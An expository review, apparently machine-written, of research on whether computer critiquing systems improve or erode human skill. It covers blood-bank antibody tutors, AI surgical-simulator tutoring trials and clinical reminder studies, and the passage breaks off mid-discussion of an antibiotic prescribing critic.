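# Whether machine critiquing builds or erodes human expertise over time

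## What machine critiquing is and how a lasting effect on skill is measured

A critiquing system, or critic, is a computer program that comments on errors, omissions or risks in a person's partial or finished solution to a problem. The solution may be a treatment plan, a diagnosis, an engineering design or a piece of writing. Programmers have built critics since the early 1980s, mostly for medicine and design, and the most familiar ones are the spelling and grammar checkers in word processors. A critic can improve a piece of work without improving the skill of the person who did it. Researchers disagree about how years of such review affect that skill, and the disagreement matters most where people have to notice a machine's mistakes.

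### What goes in and what comes out

*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defence research agency, distinguishes critics from other advisory programs by their inputs. An expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, takes in a description of a problem and returns a solution. A critic also takes in the user's proposed solution and returns a critique of it.

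Suppose a doctor is treating a patient who has high blood pressure and asthma. The doctor enters the patient's details and drafts a plan that includes a beta blocker. The program then comments that beta blockers can narrow the airways of people with asthma, so another drug may be safer. The doctor changes the plan, or keeps it and takes responsibility for it. This is a human-first order, in which the person commits to an answer before the machine responds.

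In the reverse sequence, the program reads the same details and displays a complete plan, including a suitable drug, which the doctor reads and approves. This program is a machine-first aid, meaning that it gives its answer, plan or draft before the person has committed to one. The patient may well get the same prescription either way. But the doctor who drafted a plan had to recall the possible drugs and choose among them, and then found out about a particular mistake. The doctor who approved the program's plan never learned whether he or she would have made that mistake.

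*Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (Van der Lei, 1991) draws the same contrast under other names. In the "consultation model", the program asks questions and generates advice. In the "critiquing model", the physician also submits his intended decisions, and the program expresses agreement or suggests alternatives. Van der Lei's critiquing program, HyperCritic, commented on general practitioners' treatment of high blood pressure. It took the doctors' decisions from their computer records, so they did not have to enter anything twice.

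Whether a system counts as a critic depends more on how it is used than on the software. A current language model is a critic when the user pastes in a finished draft and asks for faults, and a machine-first aid when the user asks it to write the draft.

Machine critics find faults in two ways. A comparative critic works out its own solution, compares it with the user's and reports differences above some threshold. An analytical critic checks the user's solution against criteria and known faults without producing its own. JANUS, an analytical critic for kitchen design, applies rules about bad spatial relationships between kitchen units and needs no ideal kitchen for comparison. Irandoust points out that comparative critics are less suitable where several good solutions exist. If the user's plan differs fundamentally from the program's, the critic can show that its own plan achieves good results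 but cannot explain why the user's is worse. It may also lead users to make their work more like the program's. So even if people change under a comparative critic, they may have learned to match its answers rather than to judge cases.

The reply can also take different forms. An explained verdict states whether the person's answer is right, and why. A second opinion shows the machine's answer beside the person's, without judging the person's. For the patient with asthma, an explained verdict would identify the beta blocker as the error and explain that it endangers the airways. A second opinion would show a plan with a different drug, and the doctor would have to work out why the two plans differed.

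How clearly a person proposes and a machine reviews depends on when the machine steps in. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, distinguish critics that process a whole solution after the user has finished from critics that interrupt during the task. Some programs also try to prevent common errors before the user makes them. The earlier the program steps in, the less of the final proposal is the person's own work, and at some point the critic becomes a machine-first aid for the rest of the task.

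### Where the idea came from

Early medical critiquing programs were developed partly because it was hard to get clinicians to accept computer advice. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, described ATTENDING, a program that critiqued a physician's anaesthesia plan by discussing its risks and the trade-offs between them. Miller contrasted it with programs that simulate a physician's decision-making, which in practice try "to tell a physician how to practice medicine". The journal article *ATTENDING* suggested that clinicians might accept a critique more readily than an instruction.

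Other researchers reached a similar idea while working on expert systems. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, credits work in the line of MYCIN, a program that advised on antibiotics, with recognising that an advice-giving program needs a way to handle conflicts between its advice and the preferences of a reasonably competent user. In 1983, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe addressed this problem by adapting ONCOCIN, a program for cancer treatment, to critique the doctor's plan. Hagglund adds that designers may prefer critiquing even when a program can produce the right answer unaided, because users are more likely to accept it.

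TraumAID, a later program for emergency surgery, had a similar history. Gertner, Webber and Clarke report in *Upholding the Maxim of Relevance during Patient-Centered Activities* that physicians in an early pilot disliked having the program's entire management plan continuously on display. Much of the plan matched what they already intended to do, so it was hard to see which parts deserved attention. The team therefore designed an interface, TraumaTIQ, that waits for the physician's orders, infers the goal behind each one and comments only where a difference from TraumAID's plan could matter clinically. For example, if a physician orders a CT scan to look for a fracture of the lower spine, TraumaTIQ can suggest a cheaper and quicker X-ray. It does not comment on an unnecessary chest X-ray, which it treats as harmless.

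That restraint suits a trauma team, but it makes the instruction patchy, because a physician who sees no comment cannot tell whether the order was sound or slightly poor.

Programmers have kept building critiquing programs. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* covers programs that criticise drug prescriptions using "if conditions then criticism" rules, and *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* presents DiscovErr, which comments on the treatment of diabetes.

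This history leaves it unclear whether critics were supposed to teach. Miller reported that ATTENDING was already being used experimentally to teach anaesthesia residents (doctors in specialist training). Barry Silverman, who developed a general theory of critics, was more guarded. According to Irandoust, he held that a critic's job is to remind experts of skills they neglected to apply, with learning as a possible by-product, but he also claimed that users acquire knowledge through repeated exchanges with a critic.

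Silverman and Wenig make this distinction more precise. They call the facts and steps that a task properly requires its "normative cues". An expert may miss a cue they know because they are attending to something else, in which case a critique can redirect their attention, or they may lack the knowledge, in which case the program has to tutor them on the spot. The doctor treating the patient with asthma may have momentarily forgotten that beta blockers can narrow the airways, or may never have known it. The same on-screen comment would correct the plan in both cases. But only the doctor who never knew has a new fact to learn, and the corrected plan cannot show whether that doctor will remember it a month later.

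### Performance with the system on and off

Aided performance is how well a person does a task with the system on, and unaided performance is how well the same person does a comparable task with it off. Retention is unaided performance after a delay, rather than right after practice. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of unaided practice, and never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the aid was there from the start.

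Suppose a group of doctors chooses the right treatment in 60% of test cases before a new system arrives and in 85% with the system on. Two years later, an examiner switches the system off and they manage 55%. The system has raised aided performance by 25 percentage points over the old baseline, but unaided performance has fallen by 5 points. A hospital that looks only at its treatment records will see the gain and won't see the loss until the system breaks down.

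A researcher who compares the doctors with the system on and off only at the end of the two years may also credit the system with too much. The difference is 30 points, but 5 of those offset a decline that happened while the doctors were using the system, and that the system may have caused.

Never-skilling is harder to see, because a before-and-after comparison can make it look like progress. Trainees might start at 30% (again an invented figure), spend a year with an aid that is always on, and then score 40% with it off. They have learned something, but if similar trainees who worked without the aid reached 60%, the aided trainees are 20 points short of the skill they could have developed.

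### What a sound test needs

A sound test therefore needs a comparison group, preferably one that the researchers form by random assignment. People's skills drift for many reasons: they gain experience, their caseload changes, or they stop seeing a rare disease. To estimate the effect of the system, researchers subtract the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that used it:

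effect on skill = (after − before, with the system) − (after − before, without it)

where every score is an unaided one. The doctors in the invented example went from 60% to 55%, a change of −5. If comparable doctors without the system went from 60% to 50% over the same two years, the estimated effect is −5 − (−10) = +5, and the system slowed a decline. If they went from 60% to 63%, the effect is −8. The same 55% can thus count for or against the system.

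What the test can show also depends on the comparison group. Comparing critic users with people who have no aid shows whether the critic builds or erodes skill relative to ordinary work. If the comparison group uses a machine-first aid instead, the test shows which aid is better for skill, but both groups could be getting worse. If only the critic users receive lessons or extra practice, those may explain any difference between the groups.

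Researchers must also switch the critic off during the test. A study of whether a critic improves decisions will naturally measure decisions made with the critic running, and people can score well under those conditions however much skill they have gained or lost.

The cases used before and after have to match in difficulty and in the kinds of mistake people are likely to make on them. People may remember the answers if researchers reuse cases, but a new set may be harder. To deal with this, researchers commonly prepare two sets and give half the participants set A first and set B afterwards, and the other half the reverse. It also helps to include cases that call for the same principle in an unfamiliar setting, since a doctor who has memorised one warning about asthma may still miss other conditions that rule out a drug.

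The delay before testing also matters. A good score straight after practice may reflect little more than fresh memory of the critic's last few comments. A test some weeks later measures retention. Deskilling may take months or years to appear, because people are unlikely to quickly lose a skill they have long used.

Small losses also take a lot of data to detect. On a test of 20 cases, 5 percentage points is a single case. For someone whose true rate is 60%, the standard error of the score (the typical size of its chance error) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 points. Even with 100 people in each group, this chance error alone gives the estimated effect in the formula above a standard error of about 2 points, and differences between people add to it. A small study that finds no loss therefore doesn't rule one out.

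A human-first system can store each proposal a person submits before displaying any comment, and these first drafts form a running record of what the person can do. Someone who expects a check may take less care, so the record cannot replace a test with the system off. A machine-first aid leaves no comparable record because the person never commits to an answer of their own.

### Three views and where they part

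Some researchers argue from experiments with blood-bank systems that machine critics teach, because people who receive comments on their own mistakes do better even after the critic is turned off. Others think critics correct the case at hand without teaching, so people perform better with the critic but about the same as before without it. A third group, with colonoscopy as a leading example, holds that people lose skill mainly when the machine gives its answer first, because they stop practising reaching an answer themselves.

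These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the effect on skill comes from the order in which the person and the machine answer, or from what the machine gives back, which may be an explained verdict or only a second opinion. The second is whether any gain or loss lasts for years and appears among experienced workers as well as students. The third is whether regularly proposing solutions maintains the skill needed to oversee a machine, which is noticing when the machine's answer is wrong.

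## The transfusion medicine studies and the case that critics teach

The idea that critics teach starts from the fact that a lot of learning happens in the middle of a job, when something has gone wrong and the person wants to know why. Gerhard Fischer and colleagues at the University of Colorado, who built the kitchen-design critic JANUS, argued around 1990 that software should take advantage of this. No course can cover everything a designer will eventually need, and people often can't look up a rule because they don't know it exists. A critic avoids both problems by responding to what the designer has just done. Someone who puts a stove in a bad spot learns the rule on stoves when it matters, and in JANUS could then read the arguments behind it. Fischer's group called this learning on demand.

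If they are right, people who have worked with a critic for a while should do better than before once someone switches it off.

Shepherd and Ortolano (1996), in *Water-Supply System Operations*, made a similar claim for a critic at the San Francisco Water Department. An operator drafts a plan for running the supply system, and the program returns warnings, suggested improvements and alternatives. They say its benefits include training novice operators and putting into writing know-how that had been tacit. The training claim is their own judgement rather than a measured gain in skill. A series of blood-bank studies did measure skill.

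### Finding antibodies in a patient's blood

A group at Ohio State University that included Philip Smith, Stephanie Guerlain and Jodi Obradovich ran the blood-bank studies, which dealt with identifying alloantibodies. These are antibodies that a person's immune system has made against other people's red blood cells, for instance after a transfusion or a pregnancy. Each antibody attacks a particular antigen, a marker on the cell's surface. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist, who runs and interprets laboratory tests, has to work out which antibodies the patient has so that the laboratory can find blood without the matching antigens.

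The technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of test cells whose antigens are known, and looks at which cells react. If a cell carries an antigen and doesn't react, the technologist can usually rule out the antibody to that antigen. Going through the panel this way should leave a short list of possible antibodies.

Identifying the antibodies is often harder than this, because a patient can have several at once and one can mask another. Suppose three test cells react and all three carry antigen X. An antibody to X is the obvious explanation, but if two of those cells also carry antigen Y and the third carries antigen Z, antibodies to Y and Z together would produce the same reactions. The technologist can distinguish these possibilities by testing more cells or by checking whether the patient's own red cells carry X. If they do, an antibody to X is very unlikely, since people don't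 normally make antibodies against their own antigens.

The data are also noisy, and the rule for excluding antibodies has exceptions. *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 1993; not the Miller who wrote ATTENDING) gives two. Some test cells carry two versions of an antigen and may react too weakly to notice, so it is risky to exclude an antibody because such a cell did not react. Laboratories also treat some panels with enzymes, which destroy the reactions of an antibody called anti-Fya, so a student who excludes anti-Fya because an enzyme-treated cell did not react is relying on a test that could not have detected it. Each extra test also costs money, and sometimes a patient is waiting for the result.

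The Ohio State group's expert system checked for four kinds of mistake. The first was an error of commission, or drawing a wrong inference, as with the enzyme-treated cell. The second was an error of omission, or failing to draw an inference that the data supported, such as leaving an antibody on the list when the results excluded it. The third was stopping before collecting enough independent evidence, and the fourth was giving a final answer that didn't fit the test results. The system could also flag answers that fitted the results but were improbable, which one expert called "unicorns".

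The group first built these ideas into a critic for working technologists, the Antibody IDentification Assistant (AIDA). *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used the critic with technologists who had no decision support. The critic's users made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across four test cases (p < 0.000005), with reductions of 30 to 62 percent. There was a trend towards better answers even on a case that AIDA's knowledge did not fully cover. Guerlain and colleagues attributed this to the users doing the task themselves, which gave them some basis for judging the computer's reasoning. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), an online reissue, reports an earlier pilot with 32 certified technologists, who made 29 percent more errors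 when the computer completed subtasks for them on request than when it critiqued their own work. But the critic was on during AIDA's test cases, so the AIDA results measure aided performance and leave open whether the technologists had learned anything.

### The trial of the Transfusion Medicine Tutor

To find out whether people could learn from the critic, the group turned AIDA into a teaching program, the Transfusion Medicine Tutor. Students solve real patients' cases on screen by choosing tests, reading the results and marking each antibody as ruled out, unlikely, possible, likely or confirmed. These marks make a student's reasoning visible to the program and to a teacher. When the program detects a mistake, it immediately shows a message explaining what is wrong with the step.

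The design is also meant to avoid doing the student's thinking. Miller and colleagues describe a button that shows the computer's interpretation of a set of results. Students are asked to mark their own conclusions before they press it. The interpretation then covers only the antigens for which the student failed to draw an appropriate conclusion, so students don't have to read through what they already know.

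*The Transfusion Medicine Tutor* (Obradovich, 1996) reports two studies of the program. One was a controlled trial with 30 paid medical technology students. They were in their third year of university and had finished their lectures and laboratory classes on the subject but had not started clinical placements. The trial took place at a university whose staff had no part in developing the program.

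The researchers randomly assigned 15 students to tutoring and 15 to a control group. Everyone began with a practice case to learn the interface and then solved a pre-test case with the critic off. The pre-test case seemed to involve one antibody, but two others were producing the pattern. Both groups then worked through the same five lessons in the same order. The first four covered parts of the task, and the fifth had complete cases.

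During the lessons, the tutored students received the immediate error messages. The researchers told them to make a mistake on purpose at the start to see what a message looked like. The tutored students also had a paper checklist of the steps that the program expected and a human instructor who answered questions. Control students had none of these. At the end of each subtask or case, they saw a summary of where their answer differed from the correct one and how an expert would have solved it. The tutored students could see these summaries too.

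Afterwards, everyone solved two more cases with the critic off and no summaries. One was matched to the pre-test case, and the researchers varied which of the two each student solved first. In the other case, one antibody masked another.

| Students with a wrong answer | Pre-test | Matched post-test | Masking post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored group | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Control group | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

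These students had already taken the course, and 29 of the 30 failed the pre-test. After a set of lessons, almost all the tutored students could solve this kind of case, but most of the control students still could not. The differences between the groups were statistically significant (p = 0.0013 on the matched case and p = 0.0002 on the masking case), but the control group's improvement of three students was not.

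The share of correct answers on the matched cases rose from 0 to 87 percent in the tutored group and from 7 to 27 percent in the control group, so the tutored group improved by about 67 percentage points more. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few students. On the matched post-test, the tutored group scored 60 points higher than the control group, with a rough 95 percent interval of about 30 to 90 points. Even a 30-point difference would be a large effect for a teaching program.

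The computer's logs also show which mistakes went away. The next table gives the number of students, out of 15 in each group, who made each mistake at least once on the pre-test and on the matched post-test. The p values compare the groups on the post-test.

| Mistake | Tutored, before → after | Control, before → after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out a correct antibody through a faulty exclusion | 7 → 2 | 5 → 4 | 0.33 |
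| Did not rule out an antibody when the data allowed it | 13 → 5 | 13 → 11 | 0.03 |
| Did not check the patient's own antigens | 9 → 1 | 8 → 8 | 0.007 |
| Did not satisfy the "3+/3–" rule | 7 → 1 | 6 → 6 | 0.04 |
| Left a negative reaction unexplained | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 0.50 |
| Left a positive reaction unexplained | 14 → 2 | 11 → 8 | 0.03 |

The "3+/3–" rule requires three cells that carry the antigen and react, and three that lack it and don't. This limits the chance that an unrelated pattern matches by luck to 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways for three cells out of six to react and only one matches the antigen perfectly. Six control students broke this rule before the lessons, and six broke it after looking at descriptions of expert solutions.

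The students' opinions did not reflect any of this. All 30 said they would recommend the program, with 12 in each group agreeing strongly. The control students were, if anything, slightly more convinced that they had learned a great deal (nine strongly agreed, compared with six tutored students), although 11 of them got the matched case wrong after the lessons. Obradovich and colleagues (1996), in a conference paper also called *The transfusion medicine tutor*, concluded that evaluations should rely on objective performance data rather than questionnaires.

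### Critic, checklist or teacher

The trial is good evidence that the students in the tutored group learned something, but much weaker evidence that the critic taught them, because they also had a checklist and a teacher. The researchers designed the package as a best case and acknowledged that the trial could not separate the effects of the parts.

The checklist is a bigger problem than it may look, because the tutored students could keep it during the post-tests. They worked without the computer's critiques, but they still had a list of the steps on paper, which the control students did not. Their scores therefore don't measure fully unaided performance.

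The error table makes this more worrying. Most of the mistakes in it are omissions, such as not checking the patient's antigens or not accounting for every positive reaction, and a checklist is very good at preventing those. All four mistakes that differed significantly between the groups are omissions. The table has only one faulty inference, which students had to recognize by knowing why an exclusion was invalid. The difference there was in the right direction but not significant, though with only two students against four, the comparison may have missed a real effect. Still, this is roughly the pattern one would expect if the checklist accounted for much of the difference between the groups.

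Whether technologists still needed the checklist might not matter in a blood bank, where they can keep one on the bench for an entire career, and a program that gets people to use it properly is useful. But it matters for judging what a person can do alone, and taking the checklist away for one of the post-tests would have easily settled it.

Another difficulty is that the control group also received a form of critique, though a late one. Its summaries compared each student's answer with the correct answer and showed how an expert would have reached it. The trial therefore compares two forms of critiquing, one of which included a checklist and a teacher, and has no group that worked without any comments. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that critics teach should also mention that the control group learned very little from its late critiques.

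Miller and colleagues had expected something like this. Three years earlier, they wrote that help given while students are still looking at the data has much more impact than the same information in a summary at the end. There is good reason to think so. A student who learns only at the end that the answer was wrong has to trace the failure back through many small inferences, while a message that appears on a wrong exclusion identifies the faulty one. The trial's results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the human instructor did most of the explaining. Since both groups attempted the cases before they saw any comments, the trial can't show whether attempting first matters.

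The tests were narrow. Each student solved two cases after the lessons, and both involved more than one antibody. A student who had learned to distrust any simple answer would have had an advantage, and without a simple case, the tests could not show whether students had become too suspicious. The researchers tested students soon after practice but not weeks later, so the trial provides no evidence about retention. This gap matters more if learners come to rely on frequent comments, as theories of feedback dependence predict.

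The program's history also counts against the simplest version of the view. The first version had no lessons or checklist. Students worked on complete cases and the program responded to their errors, so it was almost purely a critic. An early evaluation disappointed the designers. Many students seemed overwhelmed, even though they had already covered the material in class, and the designers concluded that only reacting to errors might be an inefficient way to teach people who make so many of them. They added the lessons to break up the task and the checklist to make the program's goals explicit.

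This makes sense because a reader needs some knowledge to learn from a critique. "You can't rule out that antibody with this cell" is useful to someone who understands ruling out and has slipped up, but someone who doesn't understand it gets a stream of correct messages and has no framework to put them in. Fischer's designers, by contrast, already knew what a kitchen was for. Critics probably teach best when people know enough to understand the comment but not enough to avoid the mistake, though the Ohio State studies did not test this directly.

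### The tutor without a teacher

Obradovich's other study removed the human instructor. Thirty-six students used the program with all its tutoring functions on, and their share of correct answers rose from 19 percent on the pre-test to between 83 and 86 percent on the post-tests (p < 0.001).

These students began from a higher level than those in the trial, so the percentage drop in wrong answers is a better comparison. In the teacherless study, 29 of 36 students got the pre-test wrong and five or six were wrong afterwards, a drop of around 80 percent. In the trial, the drop was 87 to 93 percent for students with the tutor and a teacher, and 21 percent for the control group. On these figures, the teacher added a little at most.

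That comparison is between two different groups of students, though, and the figures for students without a teacher compare them only with their own earlier scores. Some of their improvement could have come from the lessons or from familiarity with the cases. The trial's control group gives some idea of how much, since it also had lessons and practice and improved by only 20 points. If the students without a teacher took their post-tests with the critic off, as the students in the trial did, the results suggest that the program can teach this task without a teacher present. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the checklist.

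Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Successful Use of an Expert System to Teach Diagnostic Reasoning*, explain that teachers had asked for a version that students could use alone. After the study, the group sent free copies of the program to seven sites and asked instructors and students to fill out questionnaires in return. This was an unfortunate choice, because in the group's own trial, students who learned a lot and students who learned little had given much the same answers.

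### Surgical simulators with separate machine and teacher groups

None of the blood-bank studies compared a group that had only the machine with a group that had only a teacher. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal made that comparison about 25 years later, using a brain surgery simulator.

Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, randomly assigned 70 medical students with no surgical experience to three groups. Each student removed a simulated brain tumour five times, with five minutes for each attempt and five minutes between attempts. During the breaks, 23 students received comments from a program called the Virtual Operative Assistant, 24 received comments from a human instructor, and 23 reflected and set goals without comments. All the students then performed a longer, more realistic operation.

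The program is a critic in the sense used here. After the student finishes an attempt, it compares the performance with patterns that distinguish experts from novices and comments on what falls short. It measures only four things: the rate of bleeding, the maximum force the student applies with the forceps in the weaker hand, the distance between the tips of the two instruments, and the acceleration of the forceps. Students have to reach expert level on bleeding and force before the program turns to movement.

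The researchers used a second program to score each operation on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). All three groups started between −0.53 and −0.60. By the fifth attempt, the machine-taught students had reached 0.14, while the instructor's students (−0.62) and the control students (−0.56) were still about where they started. On the realistic operation, the machine-taught students scored 0.53 points higher than the instructor's students and 0.49 higher than the control group.

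The comments came between attempts, so students always operated without help. The realistic operation therefore tested unaided performance on a somewhat different task, and students who received machine feedback without a teacher did much better on it than those who received no feedback. The blood-bank trial could not show that. This is stronger evidence than anything from Ohio State that a critic by itself can teach novices, at least over a single course of practice. The researchers called the realistic operation a measure of learning and retention, but it followed the practice too soon to test retention.

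The comparison with the human instructors is much less clear. Expert surgeons who did not know which group a student was in also rated videos of the realistic operations on a standard seven-point scale. They gave the machine-taught students an average of 4.63, the instructor's students 4.40 and the control students 3.86, but none of these overall differences was statistically significant. The machine-taught students' lead over the instructor's students was large on the computer's score but only 0.23 points on the surgeons' ratings.

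One likely reason is that the scoring program resembles the teaching program. Both came from the same research group and learned from simulator data what separates experts from novices. The human instructors did not know the machine's criteria, and they worked under odd conditions, watching a screen remotely and choosing their advice from a prepared list. They may have taught things that surgeons value but the scoring program does not measure. The human ratings give some support for this, because the instructors' students handled instruments significantly better than the control group. But the ratings don't show that machine and instructor are equally good. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 0.59 points in the instructor's favour to 1.06 in the machine's, so either could be clearly better.

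The machine-taught students learned more than how to satisfy the four measurements the program told them about. Of the 16 other measurements that went into the computer's score, eight improved significantly in their group compared with both other groups. What they learned may not all have been good, though.

Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, reanalyzed the same data to see what else had changed. They compared the 23 machine-taught students with the 23 control students on 180 measurements, using the performances of 14 neurosurgeons as a benchmark. The machine-taught students, who were trained on four measurements, changed on 52 that did not change significantly in the control group.

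Some of those 52 will be flukes, since the researchers did not adjust for the number of tests they ran. With 180 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about nine significant changes in a group where nothing had happened, far fewer than 52. But a change that is significant in one group and not the other does not always mean the groups really differ, so the direct comparisons between them deserve more weight.

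In those comparisons, the machine-taught students were safer. They removed healthy brain tissue more slowly than the control students (p < 0.001), a difference of about three-quarters of the surgeons' average rate, and reached the surgeons' benchmark. They also kept their instruments closer together. But they moved their dominant hand more slowly, by nearly half the surgeons' average speed, and removed the tumour more slowly. On both measurements, they ended up further from the surgeons than they had started. The control students, who received no comments, got faster at removing the tumour.

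The program's feedback was to control the non-dominant hand and keep the instruments together, with no instruction to slow the dominant hand. Students apparently managed this by slowing down overall. That may be a sensible trade for a beginner. The experts who rated the videos may have thought so, since they gave the machine-taught students higher marks than the control group for economy of movement. But no one had chosen this trade. The program had selected its four measurements because they best separated experts from novices, and it could not detect what students gave up to improve them.

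People may well learn from a critic, but what they learn depends on what it checks, which complicates the case that critics teach. The tutored blood-bank students got better at the steps the program monitored, which was fine because those steps covered most of what matters in that task. Surgery has many more dimensions, and a critic that comments on a few of them will improve those and also change others, for better or worse. A good score on the critic's criteria can hide these other changes, so researchers need to measure some things the critic doesn't check.

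It is also unclear how much of the teaching came from critique, because the surgical program, like the blood-bank trial, included some conventional teaching. The program's feedback included 60-second videos of good and poor performance for each of its four goals, and the control group had no such videos. Students could have learned by watching an expert, as they might in an ordinary lesson. Fazlollahi and colleagues considered this as an explanation for the wider changes, but it doesn't explain why students moved away from the experts' speed after watching them.

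The later trials used stronger forms of human teaching. Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, compared real-time teaching by a machine with teaching by an instructor in the room. *Challenging Cognitive Load Theory*, a review of research on learning, summarises what is probably an earlier report of the same trial. Medical students practised five simulated operations with either the machine or the instructor. Both groups improved, and the machine-taught group scored higher by the fifth operation.

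Real-time instruction changes what such a score means. In the 2022 trial, the machine gave feedback between attempts, so each attempt showed what the student could do alone. A machine that gives instruction during the operation can correct an error as it happens. If it was still doing so in the fifth repetition, the students' advantage came partly from its help, and they may have lost some of that advantage once the machine was removed.

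The advantage also looks less secure when trials are combined. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, a meta-analysis covering studies up to March 2026, pooled three randomised trials with 281 participants. It found no significant difference in technical performance between real-time coaching systems and human experts on either the computer's expertise score or the human rating scale. Three trials are not many, and all the participants were medical students without surgical experience. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, another meta-analysis, found that machine tutoring did no worse than experts on human ratings but was not consistently better.

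That review also covers a trial by Giglio and colleagues, which comes closest to separating a machine's contribution from a teacher's. One group of students received feedback directly from the machine. A second group heard the same scripted feedback from a human expert. A third group received personal feedback from an expert who used the machine's data on each student's performance, and this group did better than both of the others.

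The result can't be explained by students paying more attention to a person, because the expert who read out the script was also a person. Students benefited from an expert who could look at the measurements, decide what each student needed to hear and say it in their own words. A trial by Yang and colleagues, in the same review, points the same way. The trial, which did not use virtual reality, added a machine self-assessment system to expert tutoring. Students scored higher on a practical exam, with better results after two or three sessions than after one, though some of the gain from extra sessions may have come from practice rather than the machine.

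The Ohio State group had built its tutor with this arrangement in mind. The program's marks and case summaries were partly meant to show a teacher where a student's reasoning had gone wrong, and one instructor who tried an early version was surprised by how many students made basic mistakes in ruling out antibodies. The simulator trials indicate that a machine that comments on finished attempts can teach beginners without a teacher, though a teacher who has the machine's data can teach them more. Technologists and surgeons who work with a critic after training are no longer beginners, and they usually have no teacher looking at the data.

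## The case that critics correct mistakes without teaching

A critic can fix a mistake without the person learning anything from it. Someone who types "accomodate" may see it underlined for ten years, click on the correction each time, and still not know how many m's the word has. Some researchers think most machine critiquing works like this. A more pessimistic view is that people also get worse at checking their own work because they expect the machine to do it.

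The evidence that critics correct mistakes without teaching comes mostly from qualified doctors at work, who have little reason to study a message after fixing the mistake it flagged. The blood-bank and surgery students, by contrast, were beginners who had come to learn.

### Reminders for busy doctors

Clement McDonald ran the classic trial at a general medicine clinic in Indianapolis. *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man* (McDonald, 1976) describes a computer that used 390 rules to search patients' records for situations that called for action. The rules mostly concerned conditions that drugs can treat or cause. Tang's later commentary, *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, explains that the program could suggest asking about a symptom, ordering a test, or starting or changing a treatment. The suggestions appeared on a printed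 report and on the form that the doctor filled in during the visit.

These reminders are a borderline case of critiquing. They pointed out omissions in the patient's care so far, but the doctor saw them before deciding what to do that day.

In McDonald's crossover trial, one group of residents received reminders for about two months while another worked without them, and then the groups switched. The nine doctors in the trial responded to 51 percent of 327 events with reminders and to 22 percent of 385 events without them.

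The crossover also gives a rough test of learning, because some doctors worked without reminders after two months of receiving them. If they had learned to spot the events themselves, they should have done better than doctors who had not yet received any reminders. McDonald found no significant difference based on whether doctors had reminders first or second. With nine doctors, the trial could easily have missed a small lasting effect, but probably not one close to the 29-point gain.

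McDonald argued that the doctors already knew what to do. The rules covered simple things that few doctors would dispute, and more senior residents did no better than junior ones, which would be odd if ignorance were the problem. He thought doctors missed these things because they had too much information to process in too little time. In Tang's summary, McDonald attributed the errors to human frailty rather than ignorance or greed. Tang also notes that McDonald already considered primary-care doctors' time "saturated" in 1976.

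If that is right, the reminders had very little to teach. Under Silverman and Wenig's distinction, these doctors had overlooked something they knew. A reminder can redirect people's attention without giving them more of it, so there was little reason to expect the doctors to remember unaided afterwards. The trial is therefore good evidence that a critic can be useful without teaching, but weak evidence that a critic can't teach someone who has a mistaken belief.

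In *Physician response to computer reminders*, McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980) supplemented the reminders with references to the relevant medical literature and kept copies of the articles close at hand. The references did not significantly change how often doctors responded, and they did not get doctors to read the articles. Since the references served a purpose similar to explanations, this result weighs against the objection that the reminders would have taught more if they had come with explanations.

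This suggests that offering an explanation may not be enough, since busy people may ignore it. But McDonald's trials offered doctors references and never tested messages explaining what the user had done wrong. An article on why a drug needs monitoring argues for something the doctor probably already accepts, whereas a blood-bank student who wrongly excluded an antibody received a message about the faulty step itself.

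Doctors also ignored many of the reminders. McDonald (1976) reports in *Use of a Computer to Detect and Respond to Clinical Events* that clinicians in a companion trial at a diabetes clinic acted on only 36 percent of events in which a test needed for managing a drug was overdue. People are unlikely to learn much from comments they don't act on and may not have read.

### What happens when the critic is switched off

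Later studies withdrew a system from a whole department or clinic. Durieux et al. (2000), in *A clinical decision support system for prevention of venous thromboembolism*, did this repeatedly in an orthopaedic surgery department in Paris. The system gave surgeons immediate information on preventing blood clots after surgery. Three ten-week periods with the system alternated with four ten-week periods without it, with four-week gaps between periods.

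Across 1,971 patients, doctors followed the guidelines in 94.9 percent of cases with the system and 82.8 percent without it. Adherence fell back to its earlier level each time the researchers removed the system, so the result is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the doctors had been slowly learning the guidelines, each period without the system should have started somewhat higher than the last.

Ten weeks may not be long enough, though. In *Decision support during electronic prescription to stem antibiotic overuse* (2017), Gifford, Vaeth and colleagues at the Veterans Affairs health system in Maryland studied a much longer exposure to a system that was closer to a true critic. The program intervened when a doctor tried to prescribe the antibiotics azithromycin or gatifloxacin for a respiratory infection. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for such infections when guidelines advise against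 it.

After a doctor ordered a drug, the program checked the order against the guidelines, using the patient's record and the doctor's answers to its questions. If the guidelines supported the drug, the order went ahead. If not, the program produced no prescription and gave advice on keeping the patient satisfied without one. Doctors could override it by entering their own reason.

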